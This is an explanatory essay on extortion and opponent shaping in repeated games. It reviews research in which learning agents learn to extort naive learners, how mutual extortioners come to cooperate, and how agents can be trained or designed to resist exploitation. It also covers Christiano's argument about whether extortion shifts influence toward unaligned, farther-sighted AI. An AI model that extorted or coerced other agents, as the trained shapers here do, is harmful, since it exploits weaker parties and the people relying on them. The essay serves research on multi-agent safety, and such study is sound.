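Two players using extortionate zero-determinant strategies earn no more than they would from mutual defection unless at least one stops extorting the other. Suppose each enforces an extortion factor of 3. The first player's gain above 1 point a round must be three times the second's, and the second's must be three times the first's. Both gains must therefore be zero, so each player earns 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

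Suppose that, during this mutual defection, one player cooperates once and then returns to its extortionate strategy. With the probabilities worked out earlier for a factor of 3, that move starts a spell of partial cooperation, which lasts until both players defect in the same round. Let G be the total gain above 1 point a round for the player who made that move, and H the other player's. The other player's strategy fixes H = 3G. The first player's strategy would fix G = 3H, but the extra cooperative move changes this to G = 3H − 26, where 26 is one divided by the multiplier φ. These equations give G = 3.25 and H = 9.75.

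A player gains by giving way, and the gain is nearly three times the 1.15 points that a player gets by conceding once and otherwise always defecting. A player who takes the other's strategy as fixed will learn to cooperate more, and if both do so, they move away from mutual defection. But each would gain three times as much if the other gave way first, so a player who can foresee the other's learning has a reason to hold out.

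### The three steps

Meulemans and colleagues tested the idea in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Each policy consisted of five probabilities, and the researchers calculated expected rewards exactly. A learning-aware agent tried to maximise its total reward over the whole time a naive learner was adapting to it.

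In the first step, learning-aware agents trained against naive learners became extortioners, even when they started out always defecting. To compare these policies with Press and Dyson's theory, the researchers searched for the extortion factor and multiplier that best reproduced each of 64 learned policies. Zero-determinant strategies fitted the learned policies well and 64 random policies badly. Meulemans and colleagues did not expect an exact match, because the theory concerns average scores in an endless game, while their agents were also trained to earn as much as possible while the learner was still learning. A good fit alone does not prove extortion, because tit-for-tat would fit too, but the unequal rewards do prove it.

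In the second step, two of these extortioners trained against each other, and their policies became cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues think this explains why M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the agents' naive opponents with other M-FOS agents.

The third step mixed the two kinds of opponent from the start. The learning-aware agents moved towards extortion by playing naive learners, and from extortion towards cooperation by playing each other, and they ended up cooperating with each other. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Such agents change their policies too slowly to see each other learn, so their rewards don't show that defecting now makes the others less cooperative later.

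Naive learners break this deadlock because they sometimes cooperate by chance. An agent that always defects can get them to cooperate more by sometimes cooperating in the round after they do. Meulemans and colleagues examined an always-defecting agent in a group that mixed naive learners with other agents like it, and found that rewarding cooperation in this way was the only small change that would raise its reward. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium, which is a state where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Agents that started out always defecting soon learned to shape naive learners, and somewhat later learned to cooperate fully with each other.

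The results held when recurrent neural networks replaced the five probabilities and had to infer from play whom they were facing. When three-quarters of their opponents were naive learners, the networks extorted those learners and cooperated with each other. This outcome depended on the training rule. The naive learners pooled 16 parallel games before each update, so a single action had little effect on what they learned. Meulemans and colleagues designed their rule to account for this. When they trained the same networks with the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group ended up defecting.

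They also tried a second game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players on a small grid collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Either player can "zap" the other, freezing it for five time steps. Agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained with other methods. Against a naive learner, the mixed-group agents left most of the cleaning to the learner, but it still earned more than it did against agents trained with the other shaping methods. This supports the view's more modest claim that a learner may do better under a skilled extortioner than under a clumsy one.

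### One agent in both roles

The mixed group needs naive learners for the others to extort. Weis and colleagues removed that requirement by having each agent play both roles. Within a game, an agent adapts in context to the other player's moves, which makes it open to extortion. Between games, training changes its weights more slowly, and through those changes it can learn to exploit the other agent's adaptation.

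Their agents played 100-round games with the same payoffs as before. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy whose five probabilities of cooperating were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it had, so it had to infer this from the moves.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms:

- Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the agent expected.
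- Predictive policy improvement (PPI) is the planner that simulates 15 rounds ahead. Its network first learned to predict 200,000 games between random strategies. In each of 30 phases it then played 20,000 more games, favouring moves that did well in its simulations, and retrained on all the games so far.

Both used a recurrent network with 128 hidden units and learned to cooperate with other learning agents, in results averaged over ten random seeds.

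The researchers then went through the mechanism one step at a time. A planner trained only against random fixed strategies learned to find a good response to each within a single game. This was the agent with frozen weights that a second planner learned to extort. Finally, they trained two of the resulting extortioners against each other. Within a game, each drew the other towards cooperation, and the updates between games reinforced the change. The planners moved from mutual extortion to cooperation, again over ten seeds.

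### Why labels and uniform opponents lead to defection

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. In one version, they told the agent at the start of each game whom it was facing. The agent received all five of the opponent's probabilities if the opponent was a fixed strategy, or a marker if it was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies and trained the agents only against each other. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

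An agent that knows its opponent's probabilities doesn't need to probe. It can learn a response to each fixed strategy and a separate policy for games labelled as being against another learner. In those games, neither learner has a reason to adapt during play, and both defect, as naive learners usually do. Without labels, an agent has to treat every new opponent as one that might be worth cooperating with and adjust to what it sees, and another learner can shape that adjustment. Removing the fixed strategies has the same effect as labelling them, because the agent then meets too little variety to make adapting worthwhile.

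Games from partway through training fit this account. Agents of both types started by trying to extort their opponents, which led to more cooperation between learners. Once an agent recognised a fixed strategy that did not reward cooperation the way tit-for-tat does, it mostly defected.

This casts doubt on whether the mechanism will work outside the laboratory, where companies and their software agents often know whom they are dealing with. If labels let an agent keep a separate policy for other learners, they could prevent cooperation from developing this way. The experiment does not show how much information a label would have to give, because it revealed the fixed opponents' entire strategies, which is far more than a name would reveal.

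### The argument that extortion washes out

In *Implicit extortion*, Christiano argues that extortion should "wash out in the long run", even if it never turns into cooperation, because agents that can all extort each other keep about the same balance of influence. He contrasts this with alignment failures, which shift influence from human values to whatever badly aligned AI systems pursue.

Mutual extortion can make everyone poorer without changing the balance between them. Suppose two agents each make ten of Christiano's $100 demands on the other, and each refuses one. The $900 payments in each direction cancel out. But each agent also spends $500 punishing the other's refusal and suffers $150 of harm for its own, so both end up $650 worse off. Christiano accepts that extortion wastes resources. He thinks it probably makes problems such as AI alignment harder to solve by creating new opportunities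 for conflict, and he considers this more important than any change in who has influence.

One commenter doubted that mutual extortion would stay balanced. Extorting seems to take about as much foresight as resisting extortion, so a reinforcement learner too short-sighted to resist would also be too short-sighted to extort. Christiano's argument therefore seems to assume that other kinds of agents are present. The commenter worried that people might be able to align only short-sighted agents, while unaligned agents plan further ahead. Influence would then shift to the unaligned agents.

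Christiano agreed that this could happen and softened his claim to say that extortion "doesn't seem to have a big effect". He said that agents such as humans, and AI systems trained to imitate them, could extort reinforcement learners. His best guess was that the shift would be for the better, because extortion would put reinforcement learners at a disadvantage and they seem relatively hard to align.

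The commenter has the stronger argument about the balance of influence. Christiano's own example of people and bacteria is one-sided. If only some agents can look far enough ahead, extortion moves resources to them.

### When the two sides are not equal

The experiments have the same limitation. Two extortioners learn to cooperate because each is under pressure from the other. In ShapeLLM, where only one side could shape the other, the learner ended up with almost nothing.

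In Meulemans and colleagues' mixed groups, learning-aware agents cooperated with each other but kept extorting the naive learners. No learners were left being extorted in the experiments by Weis and colleagues, but only because the rest of the pool consisted of fixed strategies, which cannot learn to give in. An agent that regularly meets weaker learners may have no reason to treat them fairly. The A2C extortioner, for example, earned more from its frozen target than it would have from mutual cooperation. So the mechanism gives designers a reason to build agents that respond to others, but it does not protect an agent whose opponent can look further ahead.

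Equally able agents may still fail to cooperate if both look too far ahead. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents that simulated different numbers of each other's learning steps. With a few steps they cooperated, but with many they earned little. One of the policies learned with 20 steps extorted a new naive learner trained against it, so the two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other rather than simply defecting. As the two-extortioner arithmetic predicts, the agents earned more when the researchers made them partly naive by mixing in the ordinary gradient, which treats the other agent's current policy as fixed.

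Extortioners that have not trained together also do badly when they meet. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, ran a tournament of shaping methods using Press and Dyson's payoffs. M-FOS earned 3.88 points a round against a naive learner. Against SHAPER, a similar method that bases its moves on the whole history of play, it earned only 1.42 and SHAPER earned 1.35. Both had trained only against naive learners. In a version of chicken that gives each driver 0 points for a crash and 3 if both swerve, they earned 0.06 and 0.26. Training together might have taught them to cooperate, but extortioners built by different companies could also meet without having trained together and lose a lot before they adapted.

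### Attempts to reproduce the result

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce Meulemans and colleagues' method, which they had to rebuild because no code was available. Their version learned to extort naive learners faster than the original did. It did not learn to cooperate in the mixed group, where it scored 0.035 on a measure of how much of the original result it recovered, below the pass mark of 0.5 they had set before the test. A second attempt with the original number of optimisation steps also failed.

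This counts against the third step, but not decisively. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce the published prisoner's dilemma results of two other shaping methods, so their rebuilt version may differ from the original in some detail that matters. They had more success when they gradually switched from naive opponents to other M-FOS agents. Agents trained that way earned 2.99 points a round against each other, where mutual cooperation earns 3. In the Coin Game, however, only one run in three reached the target they set.

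Their own agent, DUOS, earned 3.96 points a round against a naive learner, which got 0.90, and it cooperated with copies of itself in about 93 percent of rounds. The result does not show that selfish agents would learn to cooperate on their own, because neither copy was purely selfish. When two copies trained together, the researchers credited each with the average of their rewards.

Lee and colleagues did not test Weis and colleagues' method, which has also failed to sustain cooperation in some runs. When Weis and colleagues used A2C instead of the planner, two extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and it happened even though they had searched for the best A2C settings separately for each experiment. They prove that the planner's training has an equilibrium under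 certain assumptions, but not that the equilibrium is cooperative.

### Larger models and mistaken moves

Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large language models, which already learn in context and train on many kinds of behaviour. Their evidence comes from very small networks in one game, and the length of that game may matter. They used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and note that this works for networks as small as theirs. A more capable model could count the rounds and reason backward from the last one. No one can punish a defection in the last round, so both players gain by defecting there, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before. A model that applied this reasoning to every earlier round would never cooperate.

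Mistakes can also undermine cooperation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that infer each other's intentions in a game where moves sometimes go wrong. A mistaken defection can convince one agent that the other is hostile, so it retaliates. The other agent correctly sees the retaliation as hostile and responds in kind, and the pair can end up stuck in conflict. This did not happen against tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule whatever the other player believes. These agents had not learned to extort, but like Weis and colleagues' agents, they adapt to what they infer about each other, and here that adaptation turned a single error into a lasting conflict.

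## The view that agents should be trained against extortioners

Mutual extortion does little for an agent that cannot extort back. Its developer could instead train it against extortioners before release. Chess and Go programs improved in a similar way, by playing opponents that punished their mistakes. Training against extortion is harder because the most obvious training opponent teaches the agent to give in.

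The opponents in the training experiments below were stubborn bargainers, free-riders, badly matched partners and video-game fighters. None of the experiments set out to use an extortioner, so their results concern related forms of exploitation. Only the theory and the work on detection deal with extortion itself.

### Why fixed extortioners teach compliance

A target facing the strategy worked out earlier for an extortion factor of 3 does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 points a round, compared with 1 if it always defects. A learner that practises against this strategy therefore learns to cooperate with it, and longer training only brings it closer to cooperating every time. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people faced the same incentive. They unknowingly played against a computer program, and even when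 it was extortionate, they would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

The lesson changes if the extortioner also learns. Suppose it can choose between the factor-3 strategy and tit-for-tat, and settles on whichever earns it more. If the target always cooperates, the extortioner gets 3.73 points a round from extortion and 3 from tit-for-tat, so it keeps extorting. If the target defects against extortion but cooperates with tit-for-tat, extortion earns only 1 point a round, so the extortioner switches to tit-for-tat and both players earn 3.

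Compared with complying, refusing earns the target 10/11 of a point less per round until the extortioner gives up, and 12/11 of a point more per round afterwards. If the extortioner gives up after 60 rounds, the target makes up its losses in another 50. For training to teach an agent to refuse, each episode must be long enough to include both periods.

A target can resist extortion without recognising it. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner that maximises its own payoff ends up offering a fair split. An automated search for high-scoring strategies produced one of them, PSO Gambler. According to *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), an extortioner loses more against PSO Gambler the higher it sets its extortion factor. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing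 players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) gives the condition for this, which is that a lone defector and its partner together earn more than two players who both defect. With the usual payoffs, the first pair earns 5 points and the second earns 2.

This is encouraging because it means a search for high scores can produce resistance to extortion. But a target gains from resisting only if the extortioner adjusts its strategy in response. The target would still earn more by complying with an extortioner that never changes.

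### A penalty on what the adversary gains

A developer can also change what the learner is rewarded for. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train language models to maximise

J = u − λₑ · e − λ꜀ · c − λₓ · x

Here u is the agent's average payoff against cooperative opponents. The exploitability e is the amount above a fair payoff that opponents in a separate adversary pool earn from the agent. The other terms penalise collusion (c) and harm to outsiders (x), and each λ sets the weight of a penalty.

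If the adversary pool contained an extortioner, this objective would favour refusal even if the extortioner never changed. In games against the pool, the objective counts only what the adversary gains, so the agent's own losses from refusing would not matter. Even if the agent's score in those games counted in full, a weight λₑ above 1/3 would be enough to favour refusing the factor-3 strategy, because the extortioner gains three points for each point the target gains by complying. Arumugam and colleagues used a weight of 2.4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

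This is the exception Christiano allowed for, an agent rewarded for vindictiveness. But such an agent also refuses an extortioner that will never give in, so it loses 0.91 points a round for as long as they play.

The actual pool held only simple fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, one adversary always defected and another defected every other round. In a bargaining game over 10 points, the adversaries always demanded 7 or 8, and both sides got nothing if their demands added up to more than 10. These fixed demands come close to extortion, because the reply that Arumugam and colleagues call optimal is to ask for whatever the opponent's last demand left over, which is 3 or 2 points.

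They trained two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B. Each model first imitated thousands of example games played by hand-written strategies, and then went through reinforcement learning with the penalties. The table gives the exploitability of the original models and of the trained ones, where lower is better:

| Game | Gemma, original | Gemma, trained | Qwen, original | Qwen, trained |
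|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 5.000 | 1.250 |
| Auction | 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Bargaining over 10 points | 0.000 | 2.000 | 1.500 | 0.000 |
| Bargaining over several items | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.705 | 0.000 |

Exploitability fell in five of the ten cases, rose in four and stayed the same in one. (For Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, the paper also gives a figure of 0.703, again both before and after training.) Qwen's zero in poker comes from a version saved partway through training. By the end, its exploitability had risen to 0.847, higher than at the start.

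Some of the improvement only repaired damage from the imitation stage. When Gemma learned to bargain over several items by imitation, its exploitability rose from 0.063 to 6.031 because it had learned to concede on every item. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.141. During the same training, Gemma's payoff against cooperative opponents rose from 7.05 to 10.93, so it did not become harder to exploit simply by refusing every deal.

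It is unclear how much the exploitability penalty contributed. The training method plays the same game several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, they are 1 above and 1 below average, and subtracting the same penalty from both leaves those differences unchanged. Arumugam and colleagues note this problem and say they avoid it by calculating the penalty separately for each attempt. But the algorithm they print subtracts one shared penalty from every attempt, so the penalty would still cancel. They compare the trained models only with the original ones and with the imitation stage, not with models trained without the penalties, which would have shown whether the penalties made a difference.

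### New exploiters in every generation

A fixed pool prepares an agent only for the adversaries its designers thought of. A league adds new ones as training goes on:

1. The agent trains against all the exploiters collected so far.
2. The developer freezes the agent and trains a new exploiter against it.
3. The new exploiter joins the collection, and the cycle starts again.

In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) tested a league in a game about sharing. In each of 100 steps, six agents decide whether to claim one unit of a resource or yield. If only one agent claims, it takes the whole unit. If several claim, the contest destroys a share c of the unit and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least so far. The cooperative agents earned more reward when their totals were higher and more equal, so without protection they let a free-rider take everything.

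Savcı measured exploitability as the free-rider's share of the total divided by its fair share. A value of 1 is fair, and 6 means that a lone free-rider took everything. To test a trained team, he froze it and trained a fresh exploiter against it. He also tried a simple script that claimed at every step:

| Share destroyed in a contest | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed adversary, tested with a fresh exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
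| Trained in a league, tested with a fresh exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Trained in a league, tested with the script | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

Training with the league left the exploiter with much smaller gains than training against a fixed adversary did, with almost no loss when there was no free-rider. It was important that the exploiter learned, but the league format itself may not be essential. At the two lower contest costs, training against one exploiter that learned alongside the team, or against four, worked about as well as the league.

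The choice of reward also mattered. Savcı ran three older fairness methods through the same league, and at most settings they either wasted much of the resource or remained easy to exploit.

The script did so well at high contest costs because it kept claiming however the others punished it. A fresh exploiter, by contrast, learned to behave for the first three-quarters of the game and then claimed in about 65 percent of the remaining steps, when the others had little time left to retaliate. With the contest cost c at 0.9, an agent that contested a claim gained only 0.05 of a unit, so the team could not keep up much resistance. Savcı concludes that league training deters exploiters but does not make agents immune to them. This limit matters for extortion because an extortioner gains by convincing its target that it will never back down.

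The protection also weakened in larger groups, where a single free-rider is harder to notice. When Savcı put the policy trained with six agents into teams of 24, exploitability reached 8.8 at the highest contest cost.

Free-riding is easier to resist than extortion, because an agent that contests a claim in Savcı's game immediately gets something instead of nothing, while a target that refuses the factor-3 extortioner immediately loses 0.91 points a round. Savcı also tested the borderline case, in which a contest destroys the whole unit, so resisting gains nothing. In that case, exploiters still got 1.8 times their fair share from league-trained agents, but exactly their fair share from hand-written rules that punished excessive claims.

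League training has done worse in a more complicated game. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents trained to play the fighting game Street Fighter II by five methods, including a league. The researchers froze the best policy from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiters beat every policy, winning about 94 percent of games against the league-trained ones, compared with 99 percent against those trained only on the game's built-in opponent. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

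There is nothing to extort in a fighting game of this kind, as in matching pennies, because whatever one player loses the other wins. But the result shows that a policy can still have weaknesses after training against many exploiters. Savcı's agents did better against new exploiters, but they had only two actions. Negotiating in free text allows far more new tactics than either game.

The new exploiters also had the advantage of practising for as long as they liked against a frozen copy of their opponent. A real extortioner could do the same with a model whose weights are public. If the weights are private, it would have to practise on the deployed system, where the developer might notice.

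Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper against each kind of learner, which is half of what a league against extortion would need. The other half would be to train the learners against a collection of those shapers, with rewards counted over whole trials, and then test them against new shapers. The mixed groups of Meulemans and colleagues come closest to this, but those agents were learning to extort as well as to resist.

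### Adversaries that ruin the game for both sides

It also matters what the training adversary is rewarded for. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a developer can simply reward the adversary for lowering the agent's score. Elsewhere, that can teach the adversary to wreck the game. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and illustrate it with small games such as this one, where the agent's points come first:

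| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Agent plays B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary rewarded for hurting the agent always plays E, and both players lose a point. The agent learns nothing from this, because A and B do equally badly. Such an adversary would therefore be a poor substitute for an extortioner, which harms its target only when the target refuses.

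Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, which they define as playing a best response to at least one policy the agent could have. This rules out E, since C always earns the adversary more. Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces this requirement by adding a third player called a manipulator. In a separate copy of the game, the adversary trains with the manipulator as its partner and tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator uses opponent shaping to steer what the adversary learns, so that the adversary does as much damage as possible when it plays with the real agent. The developer discards the manipulator after training.

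The method found weaknesses that did not depend on sabotage. In a cooking game, a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with one of these adversaries. The policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary went the other way. In a second game, agents earned a point if they met carrying coins of the same colour. Ordinary adversarial training scored 0. An agent trained with a rational adversary scored 0.65 in training, then 0.72 and 0.88 when Lauffer and colleagues attacked it with two kinds of rational adversary. An agent trained only with itself scored 0.98 in training but fell to 0.16 under one of the attacks.

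These are failures of coordination between partners who want the same thing. The test closest to extortion was a game of chicken, in which each driver loses 10 points in a crash and a driver who gives way loses 1. The adversary learned to drive straight every time, with or without the rationality rule, and the agent learned to give way. Rational Policy Gradient removes pointless sabotage, but it does not make an agent resist a profitable threat.

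In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule excludes no strategy. Press and Dyson showed that a player can hold the other's average score at 2 points whatever the other does. Every strategy is a best response to such a player, so every strategy counts as rational. A developer could therefore use the method to look for extortioners, but the rule would not exclude adversaries that only defect. Lauffer and colleagues also have not proved that training always produces a rational adversary.

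### Recognising extortion from play

An agent rewarded for limiting its opponents' gains may turn down unequal deals that involve no extortion. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalty only when the opponent's play looks extortionate. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, provide a possible test, although they did not use it to train agents. With the usual payoffs, the four probabilities of an extortionate zero-determinant strategy satisfy

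p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3, p₂ + p₃ < 1, p₄ = 0

For the factor-3 strategy, p₂ + p₃ is 10/13, which gives the required p₁ of 11/13.

An opponent's probabilities are normally hidden, so Knight and colleagues estimate them by counting its moves after each outcome. They then find the closest fit to Press and Dyson's equations, which gives a squared error and an extortion factor. A small error together with a factor above 1 suggests extortion.

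An exact test would not work with a 20-round game. The extortioner's true probabilities were 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0, for an extortion factor of 2, but by chance the observed frequencies were 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. The formula would have required a p₁ of 0.72 rather than the observed 1, so an exact test would have missed the extortioner. The closest fit to the same frequencies has an extortion factor of about 1.9 and a squared error of only 0.04.

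The test can still go wrong. In a tournament of 204 strategies, known extortioners had average errors between 0.015 and 0.021, but a player that always defected also had a low error of 0.059. Only its fitted factor of −2.9 showed that it was not extorting anyone.

A more serious problem arises when the target always cooperates, because the record then doesn't show how the extortioner responds to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the extortioner's overall rate of cooperation. For the factor-3 strategy that rate is 7/11, whereas the true probabilities of cooperating after the target defects are 1/2 and 0. The squared error rises to about 0.41, roughly twenty times the average for the known extortioners. A target that always cooperates is therefore badly placed to recognise extortion, and would have to defect occasionally to see how the extortioner responds.

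If developers trained agents with this test, extortioners could learn to evade it. M-FOS changed its policy between episodes, so a record covering several episodes would mix different strategies. The test also needs a game with known payoffs and two possible moves, and it has no obvious equivalent for a negotiation in ordinary language.

In the tournament, the three strategies that extorted everyone finished 200th to 202nd, with about 1.8 points a round, while the winner averaged 2.94. The winner and most of the other leaders came from automated training for high scores. These trained strategies cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones, so training that makes an agent hard to extort may also lead it to extort others.

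## The view that refusal or retaliation should be built into the agent

An agent trained against adversaries learns to refuse extortion only if refusing increased its reward in the games it played. Some researchers prefer to fix the response in advance, through a rule or a change to the agent's rewards, because a learner that judges each demand separately overlooks how its willingness to give in encourages extortion.

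Christiano observed that people have heuristics "like vindictiveness" that help protect them. A commenter asked how this fits with the idea that humans are reinforcement learners. Christiano replied that if they are, a very carefully constructed reward function must explain much of their behaviour, because people do things that an ordinary reinforcement learner would not, such as dying for a cause. A designer could give a learner a similar reward function, one that rewards vindictiveness or any action that a chosen decision theory recommends.

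### A bonus or a rule

In Christiano's example, the target loses $100 by paying and $150 by refusing. A bonus of more than $50 for each refusal would make the learner prefer to refuse, and the demands would become unprofitable. But the extortioner can overcome the bonus by raising the harm. If the bonus is $60, any harm above $160 makes paying the better choice again. Raising the harm doesn't work against an agent with a strict rule against paying, but that agent will refuse a $100 demand even if the harm runs into millions of dollars.

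Either approach works only if the agent can recognise extortion. A bonus for every refusal would also teach it to refuse ordinary purchases, such as paying for a hamburger, and a rule against extortion does nothing about a disguised smear campaign. Vindictive people can also fail to recognise extortion. Christiano imagines a social network that subtly punishes its users for staying away, for instance by adjusting the social feedback they get, and few users would think of retaliating.

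### The policy of never paying

An agent known to refuse is not worth threatening. In the earlier example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and would have to spend $500 to carry out her threat. If she always carries it out when he refuses, she profits on average only if the chance that he pays is above one in three. If he is certain to refuse, she loses $500.

If the target will retaliate, a threat is worth making only when payment is even more likely. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500, so she needs a better than five-in-seven chance that he will pay. But Bob loses more if deterrence fails, and others may be unable to tell his preparations to retaliate from preparations to make threats.

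Deterrence depends on the extortioner knowing the policy. Every potential target would like to be seen as a refuser, so claiming to be one proves little. A public announcement is more convincing because the agent would lose credibility by giving in. The essay cites the public US policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. An implicit extortioner may ignore announcements and learn the policy only by inflicting harm. If it learns from its own losses, it will eventually stop, but the target is harmed until then.

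The extortioner can also commit first. If two programs can read each other's code, the extortioner may make no threat because it foresees a refusal. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, it is just as plausible that the extortioner commits to carrying out its threat, and that the target foresees this and gives in. The essay also reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. Publishing an agent's code could therefore make its refusal more credible, if the agent commits in time.

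The threat is carried out if the target commits to refusing and the other side commits to its threat before either sees what the other has done. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. A promise to back down if the demands clash might not help, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more.

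### Retaliation that ends

Tit-for-tat retaliates without giving up on cooperation for good, but it needs a game in which each move is plainly cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted it to games where cooperating takes many moves. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

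1. Before the agent meets anyone, it learns two policies by playing against itself. One maximises the sum of both players' points, and the other only the player's own.
2. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates by simulation how much more the partner stands to gain than from the cooperative move, and adds the difference to a running debit.
3. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1.
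4. The agent then clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma with Press and Dyson's payoffs, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and earns 2 points less in each round of mutual defection than in mutual cooperation. With a threshold of zero and α at 1.5, the punishment therefore lasts two rounds. A partner that always defects earns 5, 1 and 1 in each cycle, an average of 2.33, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. The agent averages 0.67, less than the 1 point it would earn by always defecting, because it cooperates again after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α with each punishment to limit such losses.

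With the same settings, an agent facing the factor-3 extortioner would average about 1.43 points a round, and the extortioner about 2.30. Compared with full compliance, the agent gives up 0.48 points a round, about half of what it would lose by always defecting. The extortioner earns less than the 3 points a round it could earn from fair cooperation, so if it can adapt, it has a reason to stop extorting.

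Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their method, approximate tit-for-tat, in the Coin Game. Two copies of the agent averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two defectors. Against a defector, the agent scored 16 points less than another defector would, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less. A stricter agent, which defected forever after any departure from its own cooperative policy, scored only 2 with its copy because it treated harmless differences in play as defection. Approximate tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's gains.

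They then fixed the agent's strategy and trained a new, selfish learner against it. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator or with a defector learned to grab every coin. The learner paired with approximate tit-for-tat learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. Fixing the strategy makes this a fair test of exploitability, because there is no learning process for an opponent to steer and an exploiter only has to find the best response. But the test covers one kind of learner in one game. The researchers also tried a version of the video game Pong, where training was unstable.

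A single mistake can permanently lower both agents' scores. Suppose two such agents are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, with the settings above, and one wrongly begins a two-round punishment. The other starts its own punishment one round later and is still punishing when the first agent returns to cooperation. The first agent then retaliates again, and the cycle never ends. Each averages 2 points a round instead of 3. A higher threshold would keep small errors in the estimates from triggering punishment, but it would also let a partner exploit the agent more without being punished.

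### A reward for paying back

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) built reciprocity into the reward, so that the agent learns how to return favours and harm. They call such agents Reciprocators.

The reward depends on a quantity called value influence. One agent's influence on another is the other's expected return after the action it actually took, minus the average over the actions it would normally take. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance B:

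B(now) = B(before) + other's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the other

At each step it receives, on top of the game's ordinary reward,

B(before) × Reciprocator's influence on the other

Suppose the other agent's move lowers the Reciprocator's expected return by 2 points, so the balance falls from zero to −2. If the Reciprocator replies with a move that lowers the other's expected return by 1.5 points, its bonus is (−2) × (−1.5) = 3, and the balance rises to −0.5. If it had helped the other agent instead, the bonus would have been negative. After a favour the balance is positive, so helping earns a positive bonus and harming a negative one. Subtracting its own effect on the other agent from the balance keeps the Reciprocator from punishing or rewarding the same act forever.

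The Reciprocator learns by ordinary, first-order gradient updates on this combined reward. Unlike LOLA, it does not calculate how the other agent will learn, and unlike M-FOS, it does not practise over many complete training runs. Zhou and colleagues matched all of these agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2:

| Agent facing M-FOS | Its score | M-FOS's score |
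|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| LOLA | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −0.98 |

M-FOS gained about eleven times as much relative to mutual defection as the naive learner did, but only 1.09 times as much as the Reciprocator did. The Reciprocator also led a naive learner into nearly full cooperation, scoring −1.03 to the learner's −1.06.

This is the best direct evidence for building in retaliation, because M-FOS is a real extortioner and had thousands of practice runs. But M-FOS only drew with LOLA in this test, whereas a differently trained M-FOS exploited LOLA heavily in Lu and colleagues' tests, so a different shaper might also do better against the Reciprocator. Zhou and colleagues did not test M-FOS against the Reciprocator in the Coin Game, because collecting the training runs would have taken too much computation.

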